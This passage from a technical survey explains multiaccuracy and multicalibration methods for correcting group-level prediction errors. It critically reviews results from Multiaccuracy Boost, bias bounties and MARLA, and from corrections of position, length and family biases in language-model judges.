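where f(x) is the predicted probability, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a small tolerance. For each group, C contains a function that equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. It also contains the negative of that function, so the limit covers errors in both directions. Dividing α by the group's share of the records gives the limit on group bias. If α is 0.01, the bias can be at most 2 percentage points in a group that makes up half the records, but up to 20 points in a group that makes up a twentieth.

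Multiaccuracy requires residuals to be uncorrelated with the functions in C, whereas the best squared-error correction leaves them uncorrelated with every possible function. Requiring this for every function would mean learning every outcome exactly, which is impossible from a small sample.

*Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group S in C:

|v − E[y | x in S, f(x) = v]| ≤ α for every S in C and every predicted value v.

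The full definition of multicalibration exempts a small fraction of each group, because some predicted values are too rare to check. It is still stricter than multiaccuracy. Suppose a predictor gives half of a group a risk of 80% and the other half 20%, when the true risks are 60% and 40%. The average prediction is right, so the predictor is multiaccurate on this group, but it isn't multicalibrated because its predictions are too extreme. This is the same fault as a calibration slope below 1, confined to one group.

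Both standards allow errors in groups that C doesn't contain. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions are calibrated within the community, but the lender turns away members who would have repaid. Multicalibration rules this out only if C also contains the creditworthy members as a group, which requires data that distinguish them from the others.

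Some groups can't belong to any usable collection. If a forecaster gives each of ten days next winter an 80% chance of rain and it rains on eight, the predictions for the two dry days are badly wrong. But nobody could have picked out those two days a year ahead, so the errors on those days aren't evidence of a bad forecast.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that post-processing can make any predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities. The difficult step is finding the groups the predictor fails, which they showed is about as hard as a standard problem in learning theory, where an algorithm must find a rule somewhat better than chance whenever a given class contains a good one.

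### How Multiaccuracy Boost works

Kim and colleagues turned this theory into a practical method for classifiers, Multiaccuracy Boost, which set the pattern for later work. It needs only the base predictor's outputs and a fairly small set of labelled records:

1. Split the records into those with a base prediction above 1/2 and those at or below it.
2. Take a fresh sample of labelled records and train the auditor to predict f(x) − y, once on all records and once on each part. Each time, the auditor returns a function h(x) with values between −1 and 1.
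3. Estimate the average of h(x) × (f(x) − y) for all three versions and keep the largest.
4. If this average is at most α, stop.
5. Otherwise, multiply the odds of every prediction in that part by e^(−ηh(x)), where η sets the size of the step, and return to step 2.

Suppose the current prediction for a record is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the auditor estimates that predictions for such records are 0.2 too high. With η = 1, the odds fall to 3.27 to 1 and the prediction falls to 77%, which is the starting point for the next round.

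The split in step 1 keeps opposite errors from cancelling. In the overall average, a man the classifier labels "female" can offset a woman it labels "male", but among the records it labels "female", every error is a man mislabeled as a woman.

Drawing a fresh sample in each round makes the method less likely to keep correcting the same noise. When labelled records are scarce, Kim and colleagues suggest reusing one sample and adding random noise to limit overfitting. They also prove that the loop ends, because with a suitable step size every update lowers the average cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for probabilities, by at least α²/16, and cross-entropy can't fall below zero.

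### What "do no harm" permits

Kim and colleagues call their main guarantee "do no harm". For a group S that makes up at least a share γ of the records, it limits the classification error after correction to

error after ≤ 3 × error before + 4β,

where β is a margin that the user chooses, provided that α is at most β × γ. The guarantee also requires that the auditor check S itself, meaning that it can represent the function that is 1 inside S and 0 outside, along with its negative. For any other group, the theorem gives no limit.

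Even for a group that the auditor checks, the limit is loose. With a margin of 1%, the group's error could rise from 10% to 34%. Kim and colleagues call this limit very pessimistic and don't expect any increase in practice.

The data requirement is also large. For a group with a twentieth of the records and a margin of 1%, α can be at most 0.0005. The number of records needed in each round grows with 1/α², which is 4 million here before any other factors. Kim and colleagues did not try to find the smallest sufficient number. Their experiments used far fewer records, so the evidence for the method in practice comes from the errors they measured.

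### Faces, simulated disease and income

In the first experiment, the base predictor was a neural network that classifies faces as male or female. It was 98.4% accurate on CelebA, the celebrity photographs it was trained on. Kim and colleagues corrected it separately with two other sets of faces: LFW+a, which has a similar mix of people to CelebA, and PPB, a small set balanced by gender and skin colour. The auditor received no information about anyone's race or gender.

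The medical task used 60 characteristics of 40,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and an invented disease whose relation to those characteristics differed by sex and age. The third task was to predict from census data who earns more than $50,000 a year. In these two tasks, the base predictor and the auditor did not use the attributes that define the groups in the table.

| Task | Group | Share of records | Error before | Error after |
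|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, LFW+a | Women | 21.0% | 23.1% | 11.3% |
| | Men | 79.0% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Faces, PPB | Dark-skinned women | 21.4% | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| | Light-skinned women | 23.2% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| | Dark-skinned men | 25.0% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| | Light-skinned men | 30.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Simulated disease | Older women | 15.0% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| | Younger women | 24.6% | 24.9% | 22.7% |
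| | Older men | 19.7% | 10.9% | 9.0% |
| | Younger men | 40.7% | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| Income | Women | 32.3% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| | Men | 67.7% | 24.2% | 18.3% |

The correction helped every group in the medical and income tasks. Kim and colleagues also used the same audit data to train a separate model for each group, a method that requires group labels. Those models had an error of 37.6% for older women, slightly worse than no correction. With only 4,000 audit records, the correction that shared information across groups did better than the separate models.

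These gains partly reflect weak base predictors. In the income task, the largest improvement was for White men, who were the majority. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that poor initial training may explain some of their results.

The face results are more mixed. Kim and colleagues write that the correction does not significantly affect groups whose accuracy was already high, but the error for men on LFW+a rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. In a test set of 6,880 faces, that means about 136 more misclassified men and 170 fewer misclassified women. The correction probably moved faces that resembled the misclassified women toward "female", and some of those faces belonged to men. The do-no-harm bound allows this increase, since three times 0.7% is 2.1% and a β of about 0.3% covers the rest. On PPB, the increases for men amount to only a few people.

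According to the paper, the overall error on LFW+a fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but the errors it lists for each group imply a final figure of about 4.9%. Retraining the network's last two layers on the same faces gave an error of 11.2% for women, nearly the same as with Multiaccuracy Boost, and 1.9% for men, which was lower. Retraining requires access to the network's internals, which customers of a commercial system usually don't have. In tests with smaller audit sets, Multiaccuracy Boost did better than retraining.

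### What the auditor can see

An auditor that works on images needs a numerical summary of each image. Kim and colleagues compared three such summaries. One came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. The other two came from the last and second-to-last layers of the gender classifier itself.

On PPB, the error for dark-skinned women fell to 12.5% with the autoencoder's summary, 13.6% with the classifier's last layer and 17.0% with its second-to-last. The autoencoder's summary also worked best for women in LFW+a. This is probably because a classifier can discard details irrelevant to its task, whereas an autoencoder must preserve features like skin colour to rebuild the picture. If the classifier's layers have lost the feature that distinguishes a group, an auditor that uses only those layers can't recover it.

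The evidence for this is modest. PPB's test set has 415 people, so the gap between 12.5% and 17.0% is about four women. On LFW+a, the second-to-last layer gave an overall error of 4.5%, so the autoencoder has no advantage on that measure if its true figure is 4.9%.

### Bias bounties

Multiaccuracy Boost uses one auditor to search for groups the model fails. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) opens the search to anyone, much as software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. A participant submits a rule that defines a group, along with a model that predicts better for that group than the current one. Requiring a better model filters out groups whose outcomes are just hard to predict.

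A program tests each submission on holdout data and multiplies the group's share of the records by how much the new model reduces the group's error. If the product is large enough, the system uses the new model for everyone in the group and the old one for everyone else. In Globus-Harris and colleagues' analysis, each accepted submission lowers the overall error by at least ε/2, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance, so the system can accept at most 2/ε submissions.

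Because groups overlap, a new model for one group can increase another group's error. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore add *repairs*. After each update, the program compares each previously accepted group's current error with its error under every earlier version of the system. If an earlier version was sufficiently better, the system returns to it for that group.

They tested this on US census data, starting from a deliberately crude base model and adding a decision tree for each of 11 demographic groups, one at a time. When the task was to predict income in Oregon, the test error for the Native group (Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders) rose significantly when they added the trees for young and middle-aged people in rounds 3 and 4. The Native group makes up 552 of the 21,918 records, and 86% of the people in the data are White. The two trees had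 probably learned patterns that held for most people of those ages but not for Native people.

At that point, nobody had submitted the Native group, so the program wasn't comparing the group's error with its error under earlier versions. Once the system had accepted the group's tree, repairs covered the group, and its test error didn't rise again. However, the program seems to have used the same fifth of the data to accept updates and to measure test error. In Oregon, that fifth would include only about 110 Native people, and the group's error could still rise on new data.

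The formal guarantee is too weak to settle this. It keeps an accepted group's error within ε/p of its lowest earlier value, where p is the group's share of the records. With an ε of 0.01, the Native group's error could rise by 40 percentage points. Limiting the rise to 2 points would require an ε of about 0.0005. The required number of holdout records grows with 1/ε³, and by the paper's formula it would be more than 500 billion.

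The order of submissions matters too. In New York's employment data, the program accepted the trees for men and women under one order and rejected both under another. The final error for Black people differed by 6.5 points between the two orders, although most groups' errors differed by less than 4.

Globus-Harris and colleagues also replaced the participants with an automatic search that optimises over complicated groups and is not given the list of 11 groups. Its error, averaged over those groups in 13 states, was only 1.8 points higher than when they introduced the groups by name. Its error was lower for five groups, including Black and Native people. The search had the information to describe these groups because its inputs included race, sex and age.

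### When multicalibration is worth the data

Multicalibration needs more data than multiaccuracy because it checks each group at each level of risk. If a group has 500 records and an observed rate of 50%, the standard error of that rate is 2.2 percentage points. If those records are spread evenly over ten bands of predicted risk, each band has 50, and the standard error at a rate of 50% is 7.1 points.

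Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether multicalibration is worthwhile in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They compared multicalibration with no correction and ordinary calibration methods, judging each by the calibration error of the worst group.

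On the tabular data, multicalibration didn't improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks, which were already well calibrated in most groups. It could help models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, and large vision and language models. Some ordinary methods, including Platt scaling (which works like logistic recalibration), came close to the same results with far less computation.

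The multicalibration algorithms were sensitive to their settings and prone to overfitting. They also need records that the base model hasn't trained on, because a network often fits its training records so closely that they show no group errors. Setting those records aside leaves fewer for training. Hansen and colleagues cite a result that the number of records required by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm grows with 1/α⁴, where α is the permitted error, so halving α takes 16 times as many records.

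These findings are compatible with the kidney failure example, where one recalibration for everyone moved the predictions for South Asian patients in the wrong direction. The kidney failure equation came from another population and didn't use ethnicity. Hansen and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same datasets and built most of their groups from the available features, so ordinary training had a good chance of getting the groups right. Their results are much weaker evidence about a base predictor imported from elsewhere.

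Later work has tried to reduce these demands. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies another obstacle, which is that existing algorithms round predictions to a limited set of values at every step. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) measures and corrects group calibration using weak labels, which give only partial information about the true outcome. In its simulated test, halving the measurement error took four times as many records. Researchers have also applied multicalibration to language models that grade answers.

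### A correction aimed at likely mistakes

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) search, without defining groups, for places where the base model fails. Their method, MARLA, works on the *representation*, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input before its final layer turns them into a score for each possible label.

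On records held out from training, MARLA gives each example a weight proportional to e^(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the base model assigned to the true label. If γ is 4, an example with a p of 10% counts about 25 times as much as one with 90%. The method then finds the k directions in which the weighted representations vary most and fits a correction along those directions only:

corrected scores = f(x) + AᵀVᵀz(x).

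Here f(x) stands for the base model's scores and z(x) for the representation. V holds the k directions, and the method fits only the numbers in A. The fit uses the same weights, so it concentrates on the likely mistakes.

The table shows worst-group and average accuracy when Gourabathina and colleagues used no group labels for training or choosing settings.

| Dataset | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
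|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 69.1% → 90.1% | 84.1% → 93.7% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 57.6% → 82.8% | 95.0% → 95.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 63.2% → 71.6% | 85.4% → 91.4% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 66.4% → 69.7% | 81.0% → 81.2% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% → 75.3% | 88.6% → 79.6% |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 72.1% → 78.2% | 80.0% → 81.0% |
| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3% → 94.2% | 95.1% → 95.8% |

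On the chest X-rays, accuracy rose by 34 points in the worst group and fell by 9 points on average, so the correction must have made predictions worse for many other patients. It might well have failed Zhou's rule, which keeps a correction only if it lowers the pooled loss. Whether it is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which these accuracies don't measure. Retraining the final layer with the classes balanced gave almost the same result, 74.6% in the worst group and 79.3% on average, so much of the gain may come from giving more weight to the rarer label.

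On CivilComments, the gain in average accuracy depends on the baseline. In a separate comparison where one identity group was known, the uncorrected model's reported average accuracy was 92.3%, about 2 points higher than MARLA's. MARLA still raised the worst group's accuracy by about 18 points.

Restricting the correction to a few directions helped. When Gourabathina and colleagues let it change the whole final layer instead, accuracy in the worst group of the X-ray data was only 56.4%. But MARLA has no do-no-harm guarantee, and we can't tell from the worst-group and average accuracy whether a group in between lost accuracy.

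### How closely the search must match the group

Even with enough data, these methods can fail to protect a group that their search can express, as the men in LFW+a show. The auditor could evidently tell women's faces from men's, because the images it scored highest in its first round on PPB were all of women. Yet the correction made errors more frequent for men. Multiaccuracy limits a group's average bias, but a classifier with little bias can still make many mistakes. For example, if half of a group are positive and the model gives everyone a 50% chance of being positive, its average bias is zero but its labels are wrong half the time.

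The second half is closer to the truth, but an auditor doesn't have to describe a group exactly. Suppose a group has a share p of the records, and the nearest group in C differs from it on a share τ of all records. Since f(x) − y always lies between −1 and 1, multiaccuracy implies

|group bias| ≤ (α + τ)/p.

If a group makes up a tenth of the records, a stand-in that misplaces 1% of all records limits the bias to 10 percentage points plus α/p. This explains how an auditor without race labels could reduce the error for Black women in LFW+a from 20.4% to 8.2%. The image summary it used probably contained enough related detail to approximate the group.

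A poor stand-in for a group gives no protection. In the driving app example, the flag that partly identified bridge drives misclassifies 11% of all drives, more than the share that cross the bridge. The best correction that uses the flag brings the average residual to zero among both flagged and unflagged drives. An auditor who had only the flag would therefore find nothing left to fix, even though the results for bridge drives are worse than with no correction.

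Gourabathina and colleagues tested a similar limit on simulated data with several hidden groups, each needing a correction in a different direction. Accuracy in the worst group recovered fully only when MARLA could use at least as many directions as there were groups. When the researchers chose directions by overall variation, without giving more weight to likely mistakes, accuracy in the worst group didn't improve, however many directions they used.

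They also prove a result about methods that minimise the worst error among named groups. In any division of the population, there is at least one group that, if omitted, can do worse under a solution that is optimal for the named groups than under ordinary training. The exception is when ordinary training was already optimal for the named groups. The proof doesn't show that every omitted group suffers, and in the census experiments most groups improved or held steady even before they were introduced.

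Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a bounty can't repair errors in a group that the holdout data barely include, or errors that depend on a feature nobody recorded. But if a group's error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, that is evidence that the group needs new records or new measurements.

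## Language-model judges corrected with human preferences

Developers often want to know which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, but asking people is slow and expensive, so many ask another language model, called a *judge*. Judges have systematic biases, such as picking the longer answer too often, so researchers correct them with a sample of human choices. CaLLM, a method introduced in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), searches for groups of comparisons where the judge's confidence is wrong. It reduced errors related to answer length on all five datasets in its main test. A simpler correction assumes that a judge makes the same mistakes with every system it grades. This correction moved the estimated difference between two systems further from the truth in all eight comparisons in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

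### Position, length and family

In a typical setup, the judge takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that people would prefer the first. Ideally, that probability would depend only on the content of the answers.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge the same pairs of answers in both orders. The judges picked the answer shown first about 78% of the time, and swapping the order changed which answer won in 55.4% of pairs. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict in only half the pairs, so random error can't explain a higher rate. Averaging the two verdicts removes the preference for a position, but it turns every reversed pair into a tie and discards whatever the judge could tell about quality.

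*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) asked judges that can process images to choose between an answer and a longer version with the same meaning, and found that length biased them more than the order of the answers did. The strength of length bias differs between model families, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), so a correction tuned to one company's judge may not suit another's.

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. This is harder to measure, because a family's answers may really be better. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other answers, while the Yi judge showed almost no preference for Yi's, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 points from their own judge. Across the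 four families, this advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Familiarity may explain part of the advantage, since judges predicted text from their own family more easily.

Some judges rate their own answers higher than other judges do, and some rate them lower. *UDA* (2025) found differences from −38% to +90%. Judges also have biases outside these three categories. For example, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in less common languages.

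### Turning a bias into a group

CaLLM treats each bias as an error in the judge's confidence within a group of comparisons. Let f be the judge's confidence in the first answer, and let Y be 1 if people prefer that answer and 0 if they don't. For length bias, the groups are the comparisons in which the first answer is longer, shorter or the same length. For family bias, the groups are the comparisons in which the first answer, the second, both or neither came from the judge's own model family.

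Grouping comparisons by answer position requires a different rule, because every comparison has a first and a second answer. The researchers group them by whether the answer from the source model with the alphabetically earlier name appears first or second.

Position bias and length bias produce different patterns of error. If a judge's confidence in the first answer is always 10 points too high, subtracting 10 points in every comparison fixes it. If the judge instead overrates the longer answer by 10 points, its confidence in the first answer is 10 points too high when that answer is longer and 10 points too low when it is shorter. When the two cases are equally common, the average error is zero, and shifting every score by the same amount doesn't help.

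People's choices are the standard here, so group bias measures only how far the judge departs from them. If people also prefer long answers, a perfectly corrected judge will still rate them higher.

### Opposite errors at different confidence levels

Errors can cancel even within a group, as they did for the predictor that gave 80% to half of a group and 20% to the rest when the true risks were 60% and 40%. A judge with those errors has an average residual of zero in the group but is off by 20 points in every comparison.

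CaLLM's definition of bias therefore divides confidence into bands, such as below and above 50%, and takes the worst band:

group bias = largest value of |E[Y − f | group, band]| over all bands.

In the example, this gives 20 points. Requiring this error to be small for every group is a form of multicalibration. Opposite errors at, say, 60% and 95% can still cancel within a wide band, so the experiments use a measure without fixed bands. It sorts a group's comparisons by confidence, adds up the residuals in that order, and divides the difference between the highest and lowest running totals by the number of comparisons. In the example, the total rises over the 20% cases and returns to zero over the 80% cases, which gives 10 points.

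### What the corrector receives

CaLLM leaves the judge unchanged. It uses two kinds of input, written Z below as for earlier corrections:

- the judge's stated confidence
- a numerical summary of how the two answers differ

To make this summary, a language model converts each answer into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the text. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other, which removes much of what the answers share. It then reduces the result to between 4 and 32 numbers that capture most of the variation.

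A procedure called MCGrad searches these inputs for places where the judge's confidence doesn't match human choices, and fits decision trees that adjust that confidence. MCGrad can work without information on which answer is longer or which model wrote each one. An extended version of CaLLM also supplies this group information directly.

### What determines the remaining bias

The paper proves a limit on the bias that remains in a group, including a group that nobody named. Let d be the judge's expected error in a comparison, meaning the true probability that people prefer the first answer minus the corrected confidence. Let g be 1 for comparisons in the group and 0 for all others. Within a confidence band, split both into a part that Z predicts and a part that it does not:

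d = d₁ + d₂ and g = g₁ + g₂,

where d₁ and g₁ are the predictable parts. The products of a predictable part and an unpredictable part average to zero, for the same reason that the best correction leaves residuals uncorrelated with its inputs. For any test function h of the inputs, it follows that

E[d × g] = E[d × h] + E[d₁ × (g₁ − h)] + E[d₂ × g₂].

Multicalibration limits the first term on the right. The proof limits each of the others by the product of the typical sizes of its two factors. Dividing by the share of all comparisons that are in both the group and the band then gives

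group bias ≤ [α × τ + P(band) × (λ × φ + χ × ψ)] / P(group and band),

taking the largest value over the bands. The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the tolerance of the multicalibration procedure, and τ is a noise scale for h.
- λ is the typical size of the judge's error that Z cannot predict.
- φ is the typical size of the part of group membership that Z cannot predict.
- χ is a limit on the error that Z can still predict after correction.
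- ψ is the typical distance between h and the predictable part of group membership.

The products matter because a group can be safe for either of two reasons. If Z predicts who is in the group, φ is small, and the correction can treat the group separately. If Z predicts the judge's errors, λ is small, and the correction can fix them without identifying the group. A group is at risk when Z predicts neither well and the parts it leaves unexplained are related, as when the driving app cannot determine from the hour or the route length that a trip crosses the bridge.

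### A perfectly calibrated judge with a biased group

The paper's Proposition 1 shows that no proof can remove the λ × φ term in general. The counterexample is a judge that is perfectly calibrated and has residuals uncorrelated with the test function, but has a bias of ρ/p on a group of share p. Here ρ = λ × φ, which can take any value up to half the smaller of p and 1 − p.

In this construction, Z is the same for every comparison and the judge always states 50%. The true probability that people prefer the first answer is

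1/2 + ρ/p inside the group and 1/2 − ρ/(1 − p) outside it.

With ρ = 0.05 and p = 0.2, people prefer the first answer in 75% of the group's comparisons and in 43.75% of the others. Overall, that is

0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.5,

so the judge's 50% is exactly right on average. The test function h is a constant here, so the residuals are uncorrelated with it too. Yet the judge's confidence is 25 points too low throughout the group, and ρ/p = 0.05/0.2 gives the same 0.25.

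This matches the decomposition exactly. The unpredictable error has a typical size λ of 0.125, and the unpredictable part of group membership has a typical size φ of 0.4. Multiplying them gives 0.05, and dividing that by the group's share gives 0.25. For any group that makes up less than half of the comparisons, however small, the largest allowed ρ gives a bias of 50 points. In that group, people then always choose the first answer, while the judge still outputs 50%.

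### What naming the group adds

If the corrector also receives g as an input, it can predict group membership perfectly, so φ is zero. It can also use g itself as the test function, which makes ψ zero. Both products disappear, and the limit becomes

group bias ≤ α × τ / P(group and band).

In the example, the corrector could now raise the group's confidence to 75% and lower everyone else's to 43.75%.

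This removes the error caused by missing group information. As with multiaccuracy, the limit is still looser for small groups, and reaching a given α requires enough human choices from the group.

### Results on five datasets

The main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta that also produced the embeddings. The researchers corrected it using four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest, rotating so that each fifth was used once for testing. They kept comparisons with the same prompt in the same fifth. The labels are human preferences in four datasets, but in RewardBench they are manually verified judgments of which answer is correct.

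The table gives the error for the worst group of each kind, as a percentage. Platt scaling, a logistic recalibration fitted to the human choices, does not use group membership.

| Dataset (comparisons) | Groups | Raw judge | Platt scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (73,900) | Position | 12.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| | Length | 22.5 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Arena (53,800) | Position | 16.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
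| | Length | 16.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| | Family | 16.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| PPE (10,200) | Position | 15.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| | Length | 16.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| | Family | 15.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| RewardBench (3,000) | Position | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| | Length | 13.1 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| | Family | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| MT-Bench (709) | Position | 15.9 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| | Length | 16.2 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 12.3 |
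| | Family | 12.0 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

The results for length are the best evidence that searching for groups helps. On PKU, a set of safety-related prompts, Platt scaling barely reduced the length error, while CaLLM cut it by three quarters. Naming the groups then halved the remaining error.

The gains for position and family are less convincing. On Arena, the raw judge's error was 16.11% for position, for family and in a separate test on 1,000 other groups, probably because all three figures describe the whole dataset or nearly all of it. They would then measure general miscalibration, which ordinary recalibration can fix. Temperature scaling, which only makes all confidences more or less extreme, reduced the position error on Arena to 6.6% and the family error to 4.7%. The family groups are also a weak test of favouritism, because the researchers counted any Llama answer as coming from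 the judge's own family on the grounds that Meta makes both.

It is also unclear what the position groups on PKU are. The paper describes that dataset once as having unknown source models and once as having both answers written by the same model. Either way, sorting by model name can't separate the answers. CaLLM's inputs predicted the position groups no better than chance. The paper presents this as evidence that a correction can work without recovering the group, but random groups would give the same result.

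CaLLM did not clearly improve every case. On MT-Bench, the family error fell only from 12.00% to 11.89%, a drop much smaller than the uncertainty. On RewardBench, the position error fell slightly as a percentage but rose from 3.35 to 3.70 measured in units of the noise expected from a perfectly calibrated judge. With a different judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, the length error on MT-Bench went from 14.25% to 14.22%.

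The researchers also compared CaLLM with four methods designed for specific biases. BPC averages the judge's confidence over both orders, PORTIA interleaves the two answers, CalibraEval adjusts confidence to remove a preference for one position, and LenControl estimates what the judge's verdict would be if the answers were equally long. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 rows. BPC did best on position bias in RewardBench and family bias in MT-Bench, and LenControl did best on family bias in RewardBench. As described, none of the four methods learns from human choices, so Platt scaling is a fairer comparison.

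On the 1,000 other groups, CaLLM reduced the raw judge's error by a median of 52%. But the researchers defined those groups using embeddings of the prompts and answers, and CaLLM's inputs come from embeddings of the same answers. The test did not include the groups Proposition 1 describes, which the embeddings don't reveal.

The error measure also gives small groups little weight, because it compares each group's error with the noise expected for a group of that size. A group with a hundredth of the comparisons gets the same score as the whole dataset only if its error is about ten times as large. The percentages share this property, since for each method and dataset they are almost exactly a fixed multiple of the noise-based scores. For the same reason, the paper's finding that 12 of the 14 cases show no strong evidence of miscalibration after correction is weak evidence about the smallest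 datasets. In all three MT-Bench cases, the raw judge showed no strong evidence of miscalibration even before correction.

### Accuracy after correction

Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. It rose from 63% to 69% on PKU, from 86% to 93% on RewardBench, and from 79% to 81% on MT-Bench, where CalibraEval also reached 81%. Part of the gain probably comes from the embeddings, which let the corrector learn directly what people prefer. Platt scaling, which doesn't use the embeddings, reached only 64% on PKU and 88% on RewardBench.

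The paper also proves that correction raises accuracy under certain conditions. Accuracy can change only on comparisons where the corrected judge picks a different winner. If the corrected confidence is calibrated on those comparisons, people agree with the new winner at least half the time, so switching winners cannot lower overall accuracy. If calibration is imperfect, accuracy still rises when the new confidences are far enough from 50% to outweigh the remaining calibration error.

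This guarantee covers all the changed verdicts together. If 100 verdicts change, 60 may become right and 40 wrong, for a net gain of 20. All 40 new mistakes could involve answers from one model, and overall accuracy would still rise. The paper reports accuracy only for whole datasets, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

### Assuming the same error rates for every system

Fiedler studied a simpler task, in which the judge labels a single answer correct or incorrect. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Write J for sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A standard correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

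true accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / J.

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires human labels. To save money, a developer might measure them on one system's answers and reuse them for another. The specificity then cancels from the comparison, which leaves

difference in accuracy = difference in shares accepted / J.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, showing the judges each system's reasoning without its final answer. All figures in the table are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The shared correction uses error rates measured on Qwen's answers. The last column uses PPI++, the estimator from the survey simulations, with separate labels for each system.

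| Subject | Judge | True | Raw | Shared correction | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
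| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The raw results therefore put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, although it was really 4.8 points ahead. Correcting the gap with Qwen's error rates means dividing −12.7 by a J of 0.382, which widens it to about −33 points. The 95% interval runs from −49 to −19, so a developer would have confidently chosen the wrong system.

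For the system whose labels are missing, Fiedler derives the bias as

(accuracy × sensitivity gap − (1 − accuracy) × specificity gap) / J,

where each gap is that system's rate minus the rate of the labelled system. For Gemma in biology, this gives (0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)) / 0.382, or −46 points. Most of the bias is a worsened failure, because the raw results underestimated Gemma by less than 7 points.

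Dividing the raw difference by a J between 0 and 1 always enlarges it. This is appropriate when the judge treats both systems alike, because a weak judge shrinks real differences. But Fiedler chose two systems of similar ability, so most of each raw difference was judge error, and enlarging it made the estimate worse. The shared correction might work better for systems that differ more in ability.

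Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the systems. The check would have caught the problem in biology, where the intervals for the difference clearly excluded zero. In the other three subjects the intervals included zero, but the shared correction still made every estimate worse. With a few hundred labels per system, the check can miss differences large enough to matter.

Separate corrections came closer to the truth than the raw results in six of the eight comparisons. In the other two, the raw difference was accurate only because the judge misjudged both systems by similar amounts. Even separate corrections overstated Gemma's lead in biology by about 9 or 10 points. They also require human labels for every new system.

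A judge's model family doesn't predict which system it will favour here. In biology, the Gemma 4 judge accepted 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers and 74.6% of Gemma 3's.

### Systems missing from the human data

CaLLM's tests used different prompts for training and testing, but the same source model could have supplied answers for both. The corrector could therefore learn how the judge treats particular models, since its inputs usually show whether an answer came from the judge's own family. Developers often use judges to evaluate new models, for which no human preferences exist yet. CaLLM would then apply what it had learned from the answers most similar to the new model's.

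Neither paper tests whether a correction for pairwise preferences works on a system missing from the human data. Fiedler's results are a reason for concern, but they involve correct-or-incorrect labels and a correction that ignores the text of the answers. CaLLM's use of the text might help it adapt to a new system, or might lead it to correct the new system as if it were a familiar one, even though the judge makes different errors on the two. Researchers could test this by leaving out every comparison involving one model, fitting the correction on the rest, and checking the left-out model's corrected win rate against human choices.

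## Corrections that remove the measured gap between groups

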